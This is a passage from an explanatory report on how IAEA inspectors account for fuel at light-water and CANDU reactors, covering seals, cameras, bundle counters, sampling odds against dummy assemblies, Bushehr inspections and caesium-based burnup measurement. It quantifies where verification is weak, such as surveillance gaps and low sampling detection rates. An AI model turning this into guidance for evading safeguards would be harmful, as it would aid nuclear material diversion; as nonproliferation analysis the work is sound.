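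The IAEA uses the plant's design information to define a material balance area, a bounded area for which it can establish what nuclear material came in, what went out and what is there now. A light-water plant is a single area. The IAEA selects key measurement points within it, where it determines the flow or stock of material. The three points for stock are the fresh fuel store, the reactor core and the spent fuel pool.

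The core and the pool lie in the same material balance area, so moving an assembly from one to the other does not change the plant's inventory in the formal accounts. The operator logs the move in its operating records, which inspectors read on site. The State's accounting authority sends the IAEA periodic reports on the inventory and on fuel that enters or leaves the plant.

### From delivery to the pool

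A new assembly arrives with a serial number and a declared weight of uranium and uranium-235. If the factory is under safeguards, IAEA inspectors have already verified those weights there. Otherwise they verify them at the reactor. They count the new assemblies and then read the serial numbers, measure the enrichment of a sample with a portable gamma-ray detector, or both. To save money, operators tend to have fuel delivered shortly before a refuelling, so inspectors have a short period when all of it is on site and none is under water yet.

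During refuelling the vessel is open and flooded with clear water. Inspectors can look down on the whole core, count the assemblies and read their numbers with the operator's underwater television. If the operator has emptied the core, inspectors verify that fuel in the pool instead.

The operator takes an inventory of all the nuclear material at the plant about once a year, and the IAEA checks it in a physical inventory verification. Inspectors audit the records, count every assembly in the pool and look for the faint blue glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. Under the 1998 scheme, they also returned every three months to check the seals on the closed reactor.

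Inspectors also use the refuelling visit to look for undeclared production. They examine the pool in detail, either when the operator confirms the new core loading or when the inspectors reseal the reactor. While the vessel is open, they must verify that material moves only between the core and the pool. The 1998 goal was to detect unrecorded production of at least 8 kg of plutonium a year.

### A plutonium figure that nobody has weighed

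An assembly's declared contents stay the same in the accounts until it leaves the core. The operator then lowers the recorded amount of uranium-235 and enters a figure for plutonium. Both figures are calculated from the assembly's irradiation history (where it sat in the core, for how long and at what power), without opening the fuel to weigh the plutonium.

Two irradiated light-water assemblies contain roughly 8 kg of plutonium, according to the IAEA, so the accounts would typically list about 4 kg per assembly, or about 2,400 kg for a pool of 600. If the operator's calculations were consistently 5% too high or too low, the total would be wrong by 120 kg, or 15 significant quantities, even with every assembly in place. The accounts would still balance, because they use the same calculated figure for an assembly wherever it is moved. Inspectors therefore keep track of the assemblies and rely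 on the operator's calculations for the plutonium mass. They can test those calculations by measuring discharged fuel, but a reactor's inventory does not depend on these measurements.

### How many assemblies to check

Inspectors can find empty positions in the pool by counting, but they have to identify or measure an object in the rack to tell whether it is real fuel or a dummy. Measuring every assembly takes time, so they often measure a random sample.

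Suppose that a pool has N positions filled, that r of them contain dummies, and that an inspector checks n. The probability of finding at least one dummy is:

**P = 1 − C(N−r, n)/C(N, n)**

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only genuine fuel, which is the probability of missing the diversion.

For a pool of 600 with two assemblies missing, or about one significant quantity, the fraction simplifies to (600−n)(599−n)/(600×599). The results are discouraging:

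| Assemblies checked | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 60 | 19% |
| 176 | 50% |
| 410 | 90% |
| 466 | 95% |

Inspectors would have to check more than two-thirds of the pool to be 90% sure of finding at least one of the two dummies. At five minutes a check, that would take 34 hours at the poolside. Repeating it every three months would require 1,640 checks a year at one reactor. These figures assume that checks never mistake a dummy for fuel, and they would be higher if the instrument sometimes made that error.

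Fresh fuel is easier to check. About five fresh low-enriched assemblies contain a significant quantity of uranium (75 kg of uranium-235). The 1998 target was a 50% chance of detecting the loss of a single assembly's contents, which requires inspectors to check half the store. In a store of 60 assemblies, checking 30 would also give a 97% chance of detecting a loss if the contents of five were missing.

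Seals reduce the number of checks needed by shrinking N. If an inspector found intact seals on the covers over 450 of the 600 spent assemblies, any dummies would have to be among the other 150, and 103 checks would give 90% confidence. Cameras help because irradiated fuel needs heavy shielding, so an assembly can leave the pool only in a large container. Reviewing footage of the few times a container moved is far quicker than examining hundreds of assemblies to see whether one is missing.

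### Seals on the reactor and cameras over the pool

After a refuelling, inspectors attach seals so that nobody can open the reactor without breaking one. They usually run the seal wire through the concrete slab or missile shield above the vessel, since the operator has to lift that slab or shield to reach the fuel. At some plants the sealing point is too radioactive to approach while the reactor runs, so inspectors rely on a camera alone while the reactor is closed. Where possible, the IAEA uses both a seal and a camera, so that if one fails the other still provides a record.

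The IAEA sets the cameras over the pool to take pictures at intervals shorter than the activity it wants to detect. If removing fuel would take ten minutes, for example, one frame a minute is enough. Inspectors later search the images for transport containers or anything else that could hold fuel, and compare what they find with the operator's log of container movements.

Inspectors once assumed that a recognised container had carried no more than its declared number of assemblies. That assumption weakened as operators adopted assemblies that they can take apart to replace a leaking rod, because a container might hold more rods loose than in whole assemblies. By 1998, whenever the IAEA saw a container, it treated its knowledge of what was in the pool as compromised and verified the fuel again.

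The arrangement of seals and cameras depends on where the spent fuel pool is. The pool is inside the reactor building at most boiling-water reactors, most Soviet-designed pressurised-water reactors (VVERs) and pressurised-water reactors built by Siemens. One surveillance system in the reactor hall can then cover both the core and the spent fuel. Most other pressurised-water reactors have the pool in a separate building, connected to the reactor by an underwater channel. Inspectors there need at least cameras over the pool and a seal or camera on the reactor building's hatch. They may also seal the channel's gate so that fuel cannot pass between the buildings unnoticed.

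When the core and spent fuel pool are in one building, inspectors need less equipment, but if the single surveillance system fails, they may be unable to monitor either. Separate buildings require more equipment to maintain, but a failure in one leaves the record from the other intact.

Both layouts have a weak point between the time inspectors verify the core and the time they seal the reactor. During that interval, inspectors rely only on cameras to show that the core has not changed, and according to the 1998 guidance, the cameras may not register every transfer between core and pool. The remedy is for inspectors to verify the pool during the same visit in which they seal the reactor.

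### Diversion categories and countermeasures

The IAEA publishes a list of the ways fuel could leave a power plant's declared inventory and the measures it uses against each. The version below omits instruments specific to CANDU reactors.

| Diversion possibility | Countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Removal of rods or assemblies from the fresh fuel store | Seals; non-destructive assay |
| Removal of assemblies from the core | Seals; cameras |
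| Irradiation of undeclared material in or near the core, and its removal from the plant | Seals; cameras; non-destructive assay |
| Removal of rods or assemblies from the spent fuel pool | Seals; cameras; non-destructive assay |
| Removal of rods or assemblies from a shipment, as it leaves or afterwards | Checking and sealing the container before departure; checking its contents on arrival |

The IAEA expects that an operator removing fuel would leave dummies in its place and falsify the records. No single measure deals with both. A camera can show that something moved without identifying it, and an assay that confirms an object is fuel can't show where it has been since the inspectors' last visit.

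Individual rods are harder to safeguard than assemblies. Once an operator has taken an assembly apart and put it back together, the serial number on its frame no longer guarantees that it holds its original rods. The guidance suggests numbering individual rods and designing the dismantling station with fixed routes in and out that IAEA equipment can monitor.

Fresh mixed-oxide fuel needs the closest monitoring because it already contains plutonium and is not yet dangerously radioactive. One assembly can hold up to about 30 kg of plutonium, more than three significant quantities. Operators often put the fuel under water soon after delivery, where the instruments available in 1998 could hardly measure it. Inspectors therefore relied on seals and cameras to keep their factory verification valid. In the simplest version of this approach, they also had to be present while the operator moved the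 fuel to the core.

### When the record breaks

Surveillance gaps can have innocent causes. Light bulbs and power supplies fail, and the operator may want to switch off every light in the reactor building during a leak test. The IAEA still has to treat any gap as potentially suspicious, because it has no images to show whether the gap was accidental or deliberate.

If the gap is long enough for someone to have moved fuel, inspectors return to the site. They check the seals on any area that was closed throughout, and if those are intact, the fuel behind them needs no further checks. They may have to count, identify and remeasure the remaining assemblies. In the pool of 600, that could mean the 410 checks calculated above, or all 600 if the agency wants certainty. The operator has to provide staff, cranes and access to the pool, possibly while preparing for a refuelling or a shipment.

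A closed core is worse, because nobody can count the fuel inside until the next shutdown. If the operator has meanwhile discharged fuel and mixed it up, as North Korea did in 1994, inspectors may not be able to recover the lost information even with complete access.

Most of the 1998 advice to designers is meant to avoid this expense. It includes duplicate cameras, uninterruptible power and a control-room light that warns when safeguards equipment loses power. Safeguards equipment should also have its own circuit, so that nobody turns it off by accident when switching off something else. The advice is voluntary because the IAEA has no authority to require particular design features.

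### What has changed since 1998

In 1998 inspectors typically collected surveillance data during visits and took most of it to Vienna or a regional office for analysis. A camera that failed the day after a visit could go unnoticed until the next one, up to three months later. The IAEA was already planning to send the data by telephone line or satellite.

The IAEA now collects data remotely from many sites. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, records the approval of routine remote data transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Remote transmission saves inspectors trips to fetch data and alerts them early when equipment deteriorates. It cannot recover images that a failed camera never took, but it can shorten the gap from months to the time a technician needs to reach the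 site. The IAEA also says unattended instruments have preserved continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access.

Inspectors had to send the standard metal seal of the 1990s back to headquarters to confirm that it was genuine, but they can verify its replacement on the spot. The agency has also authorised a partly autonomous robot that views the glow of spent fuel assemblies, which reduces the time inspectors spend near the pool. Deep-learning software now helps review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada.

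The IAEA puts the availability of its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments above 99.9%. This figure is a ratio of failures to uses, so it does not show how long the failures lasted or whether any occurred while a reactor was open. It is still good evidence that accidental gaps have become rare. The safeguards department paid more than €259 million for its roughly 55,600 registered items of equipment.

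The IAEA now sets the frequency of inspections State by State, so the three-monthly visits of 1998 are no longer a universal rule. It reports that its latest revision of the method left the expected number of field visits unchanged or lower in almost all the States concerned, and that it relies more on technology and randomised inspections. This makes sense where data reach Vienna continuously, but regular visits are harder to replace where a government restricts access or withholds reports.

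### Bushehr

Iran's only operating power reactor is a Russian VVER on the Persian Gulf coast, with a core of 163 assemblies. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use. This gives inspectors a second set of records, because each delivery to Iran is also an export from Russia. The agreement also leaves Iran without a civilian reason to reprocess the fuel. But spent fuel has to cool for years before it can be shipped, and until then inspectors have to account for its plutonium in Iran.

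In October 2012, just over a year after the plant first supplied power to the grid, the operator moved the fuel from the core to the pool. The unscheduled unloading drew attention abroad because the fuel had a low burnup. Press reports attributed the unloading to loose bolts in the reactor. According to the IAEA's quarterly report that November, Iran had announced the transfer in advance and inspectors had since verified the assemblies in the pool.

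That check settled whether fuel had been diverted, but not why the reactor had stopped. If all 163 assemblies were present, none had been diverted, whether or not the story about the bolts was true. With so few assemblies, inspectors could have examined every one, and checking 112 at random would have given them a 90% chance of finding at least one of two dummies. An outside analyst who knew only that the reactor had stopped could have ruled out very little.

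Access to Bushehr became the main difficulty after the attacks on other Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors did not return until 27 August, about eleven weeks after the attacks began. The agency's September report, IAEA (2025), noted that Iran had sent no accounting reports or updated design information since 13 June. Inspectors could therefore look at the fuel but had no current State report to compare it with.

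Their visits that autumn also covered the site's two unfinished units. Iran and the agency had agreed on procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared them terminated on 20 November, according to the agency's June 2026 report, IAEA (2026). Visits to undamaged sites still continued for a time, as the Director General told the Board of Governors in his introductory statement in March, IAEA (2026).

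A new war had begun on 28 February, and this time Bushehr was a target, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog raises proliferation fears over Iran sites* (2026) reported. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) dated the next inspection to 1 to 3 June, the only one in Iran since the agency's February report. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026), an account of the IAEA report of 13 November.

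An Iranian foreign ministry spokesman claimed on 9 November that inspectors had made a more recent visit to the plant, within about the past ten days, but the Bulgarian site Fakti noted that the IAEA had not publicly confirmed this. According to the November report, as published in Persian by the Iranian site Tabnak, Iran failed to provide information on its declared material and facilities, with Bushehr the only exception.

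Inspectors thus went at least three months without visiting the plant before June 2026, and roughly another three before September. Those intervals are about as long as the old timeliness goal for spent fuel, so they leave little margin. If the seals stayed intact and the cameras kept running, inspectors could confirm afterwards that no fuel had left. If the war interrupted the record, they would have to verify the fuel in the pool again and wait for the next refuelling to count the fuel in the core.

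## Counting fuel bundles at CANDU reactors

Inspectors count fuel bundles at several points between a CANDU reactor's core and long-term storage, and investigate when the counts don't match. They cannot seal the core, as they do at Bushehr and other light-water reactors, because the operator changes some of the fuel nearly every day. At a light-water reactor, an intact seal shows that nobody has opened the core since the last refuelling.

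### Channels and fuelling machines

A CANDU holds its fuel in several hundred horizontal tubes, called fuel channels, rather than in a large pressure vessel with a lid. The channels run from one face of the reactor to the other. The reactor at Point Lepreau in New Brunswick, Canada, has 380 channels, each holding 12 bundles about half a metre long, for a total of 4,560 bundles.

The operator refuels a channel while the reactor stays at power, using a remotely controlled fuelling machine at each end. Both machines lock onto the channel, match its coolant pressure and open it. One pushes in fresh bundles, usually four, six or eight, and the other receives the same number of spent bundles. The machines then close the channel, and the receiving machine carries the spent fuel to a port that leads to the storage pool.

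When a light-water reactor is being refuelled, inspectors can look down through the water and see the whole core. At a CANDU, spent fuel passes from a closed channel into a closed fuelling machine, inside a vault that is too radioactive to enter. The channels are never all open at once, so inspectors cannot count the bundles in the core.

They have to calculate the core's contents instead. At Point Lepreau they used the difference between the fresh and spent fuel inventories, according to *IAEA Safeguards* (Hadfield, Cameron and Corcoran, 2000), by the station's safeguards officer and two officials of Canada's nuclear regulator. The calculation depended on the operator's records and on the instruments that counted spent bundles. If a bundle left the core by some other route, it would still be counted as in the core.

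### More items, less plutonium in each

The IAEA's 1998 guide for plant designers estimates that about 100 to 120 normally irradiated CANDU bundles contain one significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, compared with about two light-water assemblies. Each bundle therefore contains only 70 or 80 grams. A diverter would have to remove far more items than at a light-water reactor, and more still if the fuel came out early, because a bundle with low burnup contains less plutonium. But a large CANDU at full power discharges 100 to 120 bundles in little more than a week.

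In principle, inspectors could ignore this flow and sample the pool from time to time. If a pool held 50,000 bundles (about ten years' discharge from one reactor) and 110 of them were dummies, just over 1,000 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one, by the sampling formula used above for light-water fuel. That is 2% of the pool, compared with more than two-thirds of the assemblies in the light-water example. But if only 10 bundles were dummies, as might happen early in a protracted diversion, the same number of checks would have a 19% chance of finding one.

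The bundles are also hard to reach because they lie on trays in tall stacks. In *Verification of CANDU-Type Spent Fuel Bundles Without Fuel Movement* (1988), Arlt, Madueme and colleagues at the IAEA described moving stored bundles for verification as highly intrusive and an extreme burden on the agency and the State. The IAEA therefore tries to verify each bundle once, on its way to the pool, and then track it.

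### From the core to a concrete silo

A spent bundle first passes the core discharge monitor, a set of radiation detectors in the reactor vault. As the bundle leaves its channel, it enters an unshielded metal fitting at the channel's end and emits an intense burst of gamma rays. Some of these rays have enough energy (above 2.2 million electronvolts) to knock neutrons out of the deuterium in the heavy-water coolant, so each discharge at a running reactor produces a gamma pulse and a neutron pulse together.

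The monitor records when the discharge happened, how many bundles came out and in which direction they moved. A pulse without a matching entry in the operator's fuelling log could indicate an undeclared discharge. After a shutdown the neutron pulse weakens, because most of the fission products that emit such energetic gamma rays decay quickly, but the gamma pulse remains distinctive for about a year.

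Some reactors have used an older system of four cameras that watch the reactor faces and the routes of the fuelling machines. Inspectors look for machine movements that don't match routine refuelling. Point Lepreau had such cameras, but those in the vault failed early despite being built to withstand radiation. Hadfield and colleagues expected the station to receive core discharge monitors eventually.

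Yes/no radiation monitors supplement the cameras. They sit at the ports for fresh fuel and at auxiliary ports, where no irradiated bundle should pass. A positive reading could mean that irradiated fuel had gone backwards through the fresh fuel route. The early monitors were small dosimeters that recorded only their total radiation dose, so an inspector could learn at the next visit that something irradiated had passed, but not when. By 2000 Point Lepreau was replacing them with electronic detectors that record the time, duration and energy of each event.

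On the normal route, the bundle next passes a spent-fuel bundle counter at the entrance to the pool. The counter has several gamma-ray detectors placed close together along the path. The order in which they respond shows which way the bundle is moving, so inspectors can tell an arrival from a return to the reactor. The number of arrivals should match both the operator's declared receipts and the count from the core discharge monitor.

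Cameras cover the entire exposed surface of the pool, because stored fuel can leave only through the water surface or back past the counter. Inspectors compare the images with the operator's records, as they do at light-water reactors. CANDU fuel also has a second layer of protection that light-water assemblies usually lack.

Once there are enough bundles to fill a storage stack, staff place an IAEA cover over it and fit a seal while an inspector supervises. To meet the old timeliness goal, they had to do this within three months of the bundles passing the counter. The seal has to work under metres of water. *The CANDU Irradiated Fuel Safeguards Sealing System at the Threshold of Implementation* (White, Stirling and Kupca, 1985) describes a seal containing a wire coil with a unique ultrasonic signature. Inspectors record the signature at installation and read it again later. A changed signature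 would suggest that somebody had opened or replaced the seal.

If a camera stops working, inspectors can read the seals on the stacks and limit further checks to the loose bundles.

The last stage is dry storage. At Point Lepreau, staff loaded the fuel into baskets and took it about a mile to concrete silos, beyond the range of the station's cameras. Inspectors therefore had to attend every transfer. As the bundles left the pool, inspectors counted them and checked their radiation. They then went with the shipment and watched staff load the silo, which was then closed with two independent seals. If fewer bundles reached the silo than left the pool, that would indicate a loss on the way.

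### Where the counts should agree

If an operator declares 12 channel visits in a week, with eight bundles replaced at each, the declared discharge is 96 bundles. The two instruments should show the same total, but in some of the hypothetical cases below they do not.

| Declared discharges | Core discharge monitor | Bundle counter | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 96 | 96 | None |
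| 96 | 96 | 94 | Where are the two bundles that left the core? |
| 96 | 98 | 98 | What were the two extra items, and when did they enter the core? |
| 96 | 94 | 96 | Did the monitor miss a discharge, or did two bundles come from elsewhere? |

The second case is the clearest sign of a missing bundle. Detecting it takes both instruments, because the core discharge monitor shows that the fuel left the core and the bundle counter shows that it did not arrive. Inspectors know roughly when the bundles left, so they can look for the fuelling machine in the camera images from those hours.

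The third case is relevant to undeclared production because the monitor responds to any strongly irradiated item, whether or not the operator has reported it. The fresh fuel store is a further check, since each visit should use one fresh bundle for every spent one removed. If the operator took only 96 fresh bundles from the store but 98 items came out of the core, the other two may have entered as unreported material.

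The two totals can also differ when no fuel has been diverted. Spent bundles may wait in the fuelling machine for hours before they reach the pool, so one total can be ahead of the other at midnight on the last day of the week. Inspectors therefore need to match individual fuelling operations as well as weekly totals. Both instruments only count bundles, so agreement between them doesn't establish how much plutonium each bundle contains.

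### The development of the instruments

Engineers began work on such counters in the 1970s. Campbell and Todd (1975), in *An Irradiated Fuel Bundle Counter*, described a prototype from Sandia Laboratories in the United States that could run unattended at a reactor refuelled on-load. Canada then developed a version for its own 600-megawatt design. Allen and Stirling (1979), in *Performance of a Prototype Spent Fuel Bundle Counter*, reported on a unit with four Geiger counters and a microprocessor that converted their signals into a printed log of bundle movements. They tested it on a fuel-transfer simulator, which could show that the logic worked but not how the counter would perform after years in a power station.

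The work also had a political purpose. According to Nuclear Heritage's *Model of Safeguards bundle counter and seal*, a Canadian museum note, "American interests" were claiming in the early 1980s that nobody could safeguard a reactor refuelled at power. Canada's regulator responded by funding bundle counters, cameras and sealed storage cages. The note gives only the Canadian side, but the criticism was reasonable while the instruments were still new.

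Installing bundle counters in existing plants was another problem. *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program*, by Stirling, Allen and Shorey, reported that the design of the fuel-handling equipment strongly affects both the cost and the effectiveness of safeguards. The detectors need openings in the wall of the fuel path, which are much easier to provide before the concrete is poured. *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B* (Ironside and Gordon, 1985) described the IAEA's first retrofit at a multi-reactor CANDU station, a 3,000-megawatt plant in Ontario whose designers had made no provision for a counter. The installers fitted the work into the normal preparations for start-up.

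Bundle counters could not show what happened between the core and the pool. In the summer of 1987, researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the IAEA tested whether radiation detectors could register fuel as it left the core of Unit 3 at the neighbouring Bruce A station. *Proof-of-Principle Measurements for an NDA-Based Core Discharge Monitor* (1990) presents the results. NDA stands for non-destructive assay.

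The researchers put their detectors on the trolley that carried a fuelling machine between the reactor and the storage area, with about 1.4 tonnes of lead to protect the electronics. The equipment ran unattended for five weeks and took a reading about every ten seconds. One type of detector used beryllium and another used deuterium to convert high-energy gamma rays into neutrons they could count. Two ionisation chambers, one shielded and one bare, measured the total gamma radiation.

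At this reactor the machines pushed bundles out in pairs. Each push produced a clear peak, between three and nine times as high as the surrounding signal, in every detector except the shielded chamber. Fuel from near the centre of the core gave higher peaks because it had received more neutrons. The detectors also registered the machine's movement to the storage area and the transfer of the fuel into the port, about five hours after the first push.

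To confirm that the signal came from freshly discharged fuel, the researchers measured how quickly it faded. They found three half-lives, of about 75 minutes, 16 minutes and 52 seconds. A signal from caesium or cobalt contamination would have faded over years.

The test showed convincingly that an instrument could count discharges, but the researchers had help interpreting the data. They could not explain a large plateau in the readings until the station's fuelling staff told them it came from the machine moving down onto the trolley beside the detectors. An inspector could not rely on the operator under inspection to explain the signals.

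Permanent monitors produced more data than anyone could comfortably read. *Automated Software Analysis of Nuclear Core Discharge Data*, by Larson, Halbig and colleagues, describes an installation with two detector stations on each face of the reactor, which generated about 157,000 readings a day. Their program searched for sudden changes from the running average and marked those large enough to be fuel pushes. An inspector could then compare the number of pushes with the declaration.

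The program performed well on the available data, but the data covered only about 30 days and 170 discharges, all made while the operator was rearranging fuel during the reactor's start-up. The developers warned inspectors not to use the program as a substitute for examining the data themselves.

In 1995 Canada began developing the VXI Integrated Fuel Monitor (VIFM) to replace the ageing bundle counters. A single cabinet could hold modules for bundle counters, core discharge monitors and yes/no monitors. Truong, Keeffe and colleagues noted in *Inspector Training for VIFM Equipment* that the IAEA was losing many of its most experienced inspectors to retirement just as the equipment was becoming more complicated. New inspectors studied at home from a CD-ROM, then attended a two-day workshop where they practised reading discharge data with an expert from the manufacturer.

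The IAEA later introduced software that analyses data from the discharge monitor and the bundle counter together. It worked poorly at some CANDU plants that use the "fuel separator" refuelling method, because the discharge signal is hard to break down into signals from individual bundles. *Core Discharge Monitor Machine Learning Algorithm For Candus With Fuel Separator Method* (Alessandrello, Mingrone and Bertl, 2021) compared three kinds of machine learning on this problem.

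Recurrent neural networks gave good results but needed a lot of computing and were harder to build into the software. Decision trees, which classify a signal through a series of simple tests, did at least as well, and people could follow how they reached a result. The IAEA chose decision trees for these plants. Alessandrello and colleagues reported that counting efficiency improved by more than 20% over traditional algorithms. An inspector would also want to know how often the software misses a bundle or counts one twice, since a few such errors would create false discrepancies with the bundle counter.

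### What a count reveals about early discharge

A core discharge monitor supplies the bundle count for calculating average burnup and also indicates the reactor's power. When no fuel is moving, it detects radiation from nitrogen isotopes that form in the coolant, and this radiation rises and falls with reactor power. Larson and colleagues estimated the power to within about 5% from a single detector channel and expected a more accurate estimate from averaging all the channels.

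The IAEA can therefore estimate average burnup without relying entirely on the operator's measurements. This estimate would reveal if the operator discharged all the fuel early, but not if it discharged only 100 of the year's 5,300 bundles early, because that would change the average by less than the error in the power estimate.

To find those 100 bundles, inspectors have to know how long each one was in the core, which they cannot learn by counting. Even an ordinary push removes bundles of different ages. In a channel of 12 bundles, a push of eight removes four that arrived with the previous push and four from the one before that. The operator's fuelling records show which bundles went into which channel and when. If inspectors trust those records, they can calculate the burnup of every bundle.

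Larson and colleagues tried to extract some of this information from the discharge signal. The height of a peak depends on the fuel's burnup and its distance from the detector, so an inspector would need to know the channel before estimating burnup. The team tried to find the channel by comparing peaks from two detectors on the same reactor face, but the readings scattered too widely for a simple formula. They then turned to neural networks and described burnup as a difficult problem with many variables.

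Inspectors can check the fuelling records more directly by reading the bundles' serial numbers. Lee, Cha and colleagues reported in *Instrument Development for Safeguards Implementation on Spent CANDU Fuels in Korea* that South Korea had developed an underwater reader for these numbers, along with instruments for verifying fuel in the pool and in dry storage. The serial number lets inspectors look up a bundle's declared history, but they have to measure the fuel to test whether that history is true.

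### The cost in inspectors' time

Counting every bundle takes more effort than sealing a vessel. In 2000, inspectors visited Point Lepreau every three months to audit the books, compare the bundle counter with the fuel-loading records and service the equipment. The annual inventory check took two IAEA inspectors and a Canadian official three or four days, and the station had to provide about as much staff time. Before the station received a permanent video system, the IAEA also came every month to change the film in half a dozen cameras.

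Dry storage was far more burdensome. An IAEA inspector had to accompany every transfer, so the agency was present for most of the summer and station staff could not schedule the work entirely as they wished. Hadfield and colleagues hoped to replace the escort with unattended instruments, and pointed to a prototype at Argentina's Embalse reactor that used radio transmitters and remote monitoring.

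They also expected the Additional Protocol to give the IAEA enough confidence that there were no hidden reprocessing plants for it to accept a less immediate check on each transfer. Canada is a favourable case for this because the IAEA has wide access there and years of consistent records.

Canada later adopted the IAEA's "integrated safeguards", under which inspections can be less frequent and come at random times so that the operator cannot prepare for them. Whitlock and Trask reported in 2011 that remote monitoring and fewer inspections had brought "significant efficiencies" in checking both daily refuelling and dry-storage transfers. They gave no figures and still described CANDU reactors as more expensive for the IAEA to safeguard than other designs.

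### Live plant data and neutrons outside the building

The "operational transparency" that Whitlock and Trask proposed would use measurements of neutron levels in the core, temperatures, pressures and the positions of the fuelling machines. IAEA software, at the site or in Vienna, would reduce hundreds of these signals to fewer than ten indicators of significant departures from normal operation. The IAEA can already request operating data, but in practice examines it only after something looks wrong.

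The fuelling-machine positions would be especially useful because they identify the channel. The software could predict from core conditions which channels the operator should refuel, then compare the prediction with the machine movements and the discharge monitor's data. Repeated early refuelling of the same channel would stand out even if the total number of bundles looked normal.

However, the data would come from the operator's own instruments. Whitlock and Trask argued that false data would be hard to sustain because hundreds of signals from a reactor depend on one another, and they suggested adding a verifiable signature to each signal at its source. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper did not test them against anyone trying to deceive the system. Until someone does, operational data would be more useful for directing inspectors' attention than for replacing the IAEA's own counters.

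Neutron detectors outside the reactor building would avoid that dependence on the operator's instruments. A small number of neutrons escape through the shielding, and researchers at Canadian Nuclear Laboratories measured them up to 100 metres from a research reactor. At a given power, the neutron count changed with the mix of fissile isotopes in the core. The researchers also found signs of spent fuel moving during refuelling in measurements outside a power reactor's containment.

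*Neutron Detection Monitoring Outside Of Containment Of A Power Reactor* (Van der Ende, Cellucci and colleagues, 2021) describes a nine-month campaign at Darlington Unit 2, a CANDU reactor in Ontario that had restarted after refurbishment with all new fuel. The campaign aimed to follow the core as it settled into its usual mixture of fresh and older fuel. This is a large change, so a detector that can follow it may still be unable to notice 100 bundles removed early. The neutron detector, like the antineutrino detector that other researchers tested at Point Lepreau, measures the core as a whole and cannot count bundles.

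### India's reactors outside safeguards

All these methods depend on an agreement that lets the IAEA install instruments and see records. India has no such obligation for several of its heavy-water reactors, which descend from the CANDU design. In its 2006 plan to separate its civilian and military programmes, India offered to place under safeguards by 2014 14 of the 22 power reactors it had or was building. The eight it kept outside are all heavy-water reactors: four at Kaiga, two at Tarapur and two at the Madras station in Kalpakkam.

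The eight reactors have a combined nominal capacity of about 2,400 megawatts. If all ran at full power and normal burnup, they would discharge roughly a tonne of spent fuel a day, containing about 4 kg of plutonium, or half a significant quantity. India has since started larger heavy-water reactors and decides for itself whether to declare each new one civilian, so there may now be more than eight.

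A reactor's place on this list is not evidence that India uses it for weapons. But the IAEA has no bundle counts from these eight plants, no seals on their spent fuel and no right to inspect their fuelling records. An inspector would need to find out the fuel's burnup, but outside analysts still have to assume it, as Nayyar and colleagues did in 1997.

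## Measuring burnup in discharged fuel

Inspectors cannot directly measure the plutonium in a spent fuel assembly from outside. Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons, but other substances in the fuel emit far more of both. Fission products, the fragments of split atoms, emit nearly all the gamma rays. Most of the neutrons come from curium-244, a heavy isotope that forms when plutonium keeps absorbing neutrons. Bernstein and colleagues explain that this stronger radiation masks the signal from the uranium and plutonium.

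Inspectors test the operator's declaration of the fuel's initial enrichment, burnup and cooling time, which is the time since it left the core. A computer program can use these figures to calculate how strongly the assembly should radiate. If the measured radiation agrees, inspectors have grounds to accept the plutonium figure calculated from the same declared history. But a different history could produce the same reading, so a single measurement is weak evidence.

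### The glow in the pool

Gamma rays from spent fuel knock electrons loose in the surrounding water. Some of these electrons move faster than light does in water and emit a blue glow called Cerenkov light. Inspectors look for this glow at the annual inventory check. According to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009), they view it with a night-vision device tuned to its spectrum.

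Inspectors can check spent fuel for its Cherenkov glow quickly, without moving the fuel or putting equipment in the water. According to Bernstein and colleagues, this essentially confirms that spent fuel is present and exceeds a certain level of radioactivity. It does not measure burnup, because an assembly may look dim after decades of cooling or after only a short time in the core. When the glow is too weak, inspectors look for gamma rays from caesium-137 instead.

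### Caesium as a measure of burnup

Caesium-137 is a fission product. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 yield almost the same amount of it per fission, so the quantity in the fuel rises nearly in proportion to the heat released. With a half-life of 30 years, little of it decays while the fuel is in the core. *Conditioning the gamma spectrometer for activity measurement at very high background* (2013) adds that the power history has little effect on the result. For fuel of a given mass:

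**caesium-137 activity = k × burnup × 2^(−T/30)**

Here T is the cooling time in years, and k is a constant that inspectors can determine from assemblies with a known history. A 3% error in the measured activity causes a 3% error in the calculated burnup. A one-year error in the cooling time causes an error of only about 2.3%.

The activity of caesium-137 is difficult to measure accurately. The isotope can be identified by its gamma ray of 662 thousand electronvolts (keV), but the uranium absorbs most of those from the middle of the assembly, so a detector outside responds mainly to the outer rods. In recently discharged fuel, other isotopes emit gamma rays of nearly the same energy, such as iodine-132 at 667.7 keV. The 2013 paper, on the fuel balls of pebble-bed reactors, therefore calls for a detector that can separate energies to better than 2 keV. High-purity germanium detectors can do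 this, though intense radiation from the fuel makes the caesium count less precise.

A second method uses the ratio of caesium-134 to caesium-137. Caesium-134 forms when caesium-133, a stable fission product, absorbs a neutron. Because this takes two steps, its quantity grows roughly with the square of the burnup, and the ratio grows roughly in proportion to burnup. A detector records both isotopes at once, so its distance from the fuel has little effect on the measured ratio. The ratio also depends on the initial enrichment, which affects the neutron exposure needed to reach a given burnup.

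The disadvantage is that caesium-134 has a half-life of only about two years, so the ratio halves roughly every 2.2 years after discharge. An inspector who assumed a cooling time one year too short would underestimate the burnup by about 27%. But if both caesium readings are accurate, the inspector can also calculate the cooling time. Dividing the ratio by the caesium-137 activity cancels the burnup and leaves a quantity that halves about every 2.4 years. The inspector calculates the cooling time from this quantity, then uses the cooling time to find the burnup.

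Twenty years after discharge, only about a thousandth of the caesium-134 remains. Europium-154, with a half-life of 8.6 years, is more useful for fuel of that age, since about a fifth of it is left.

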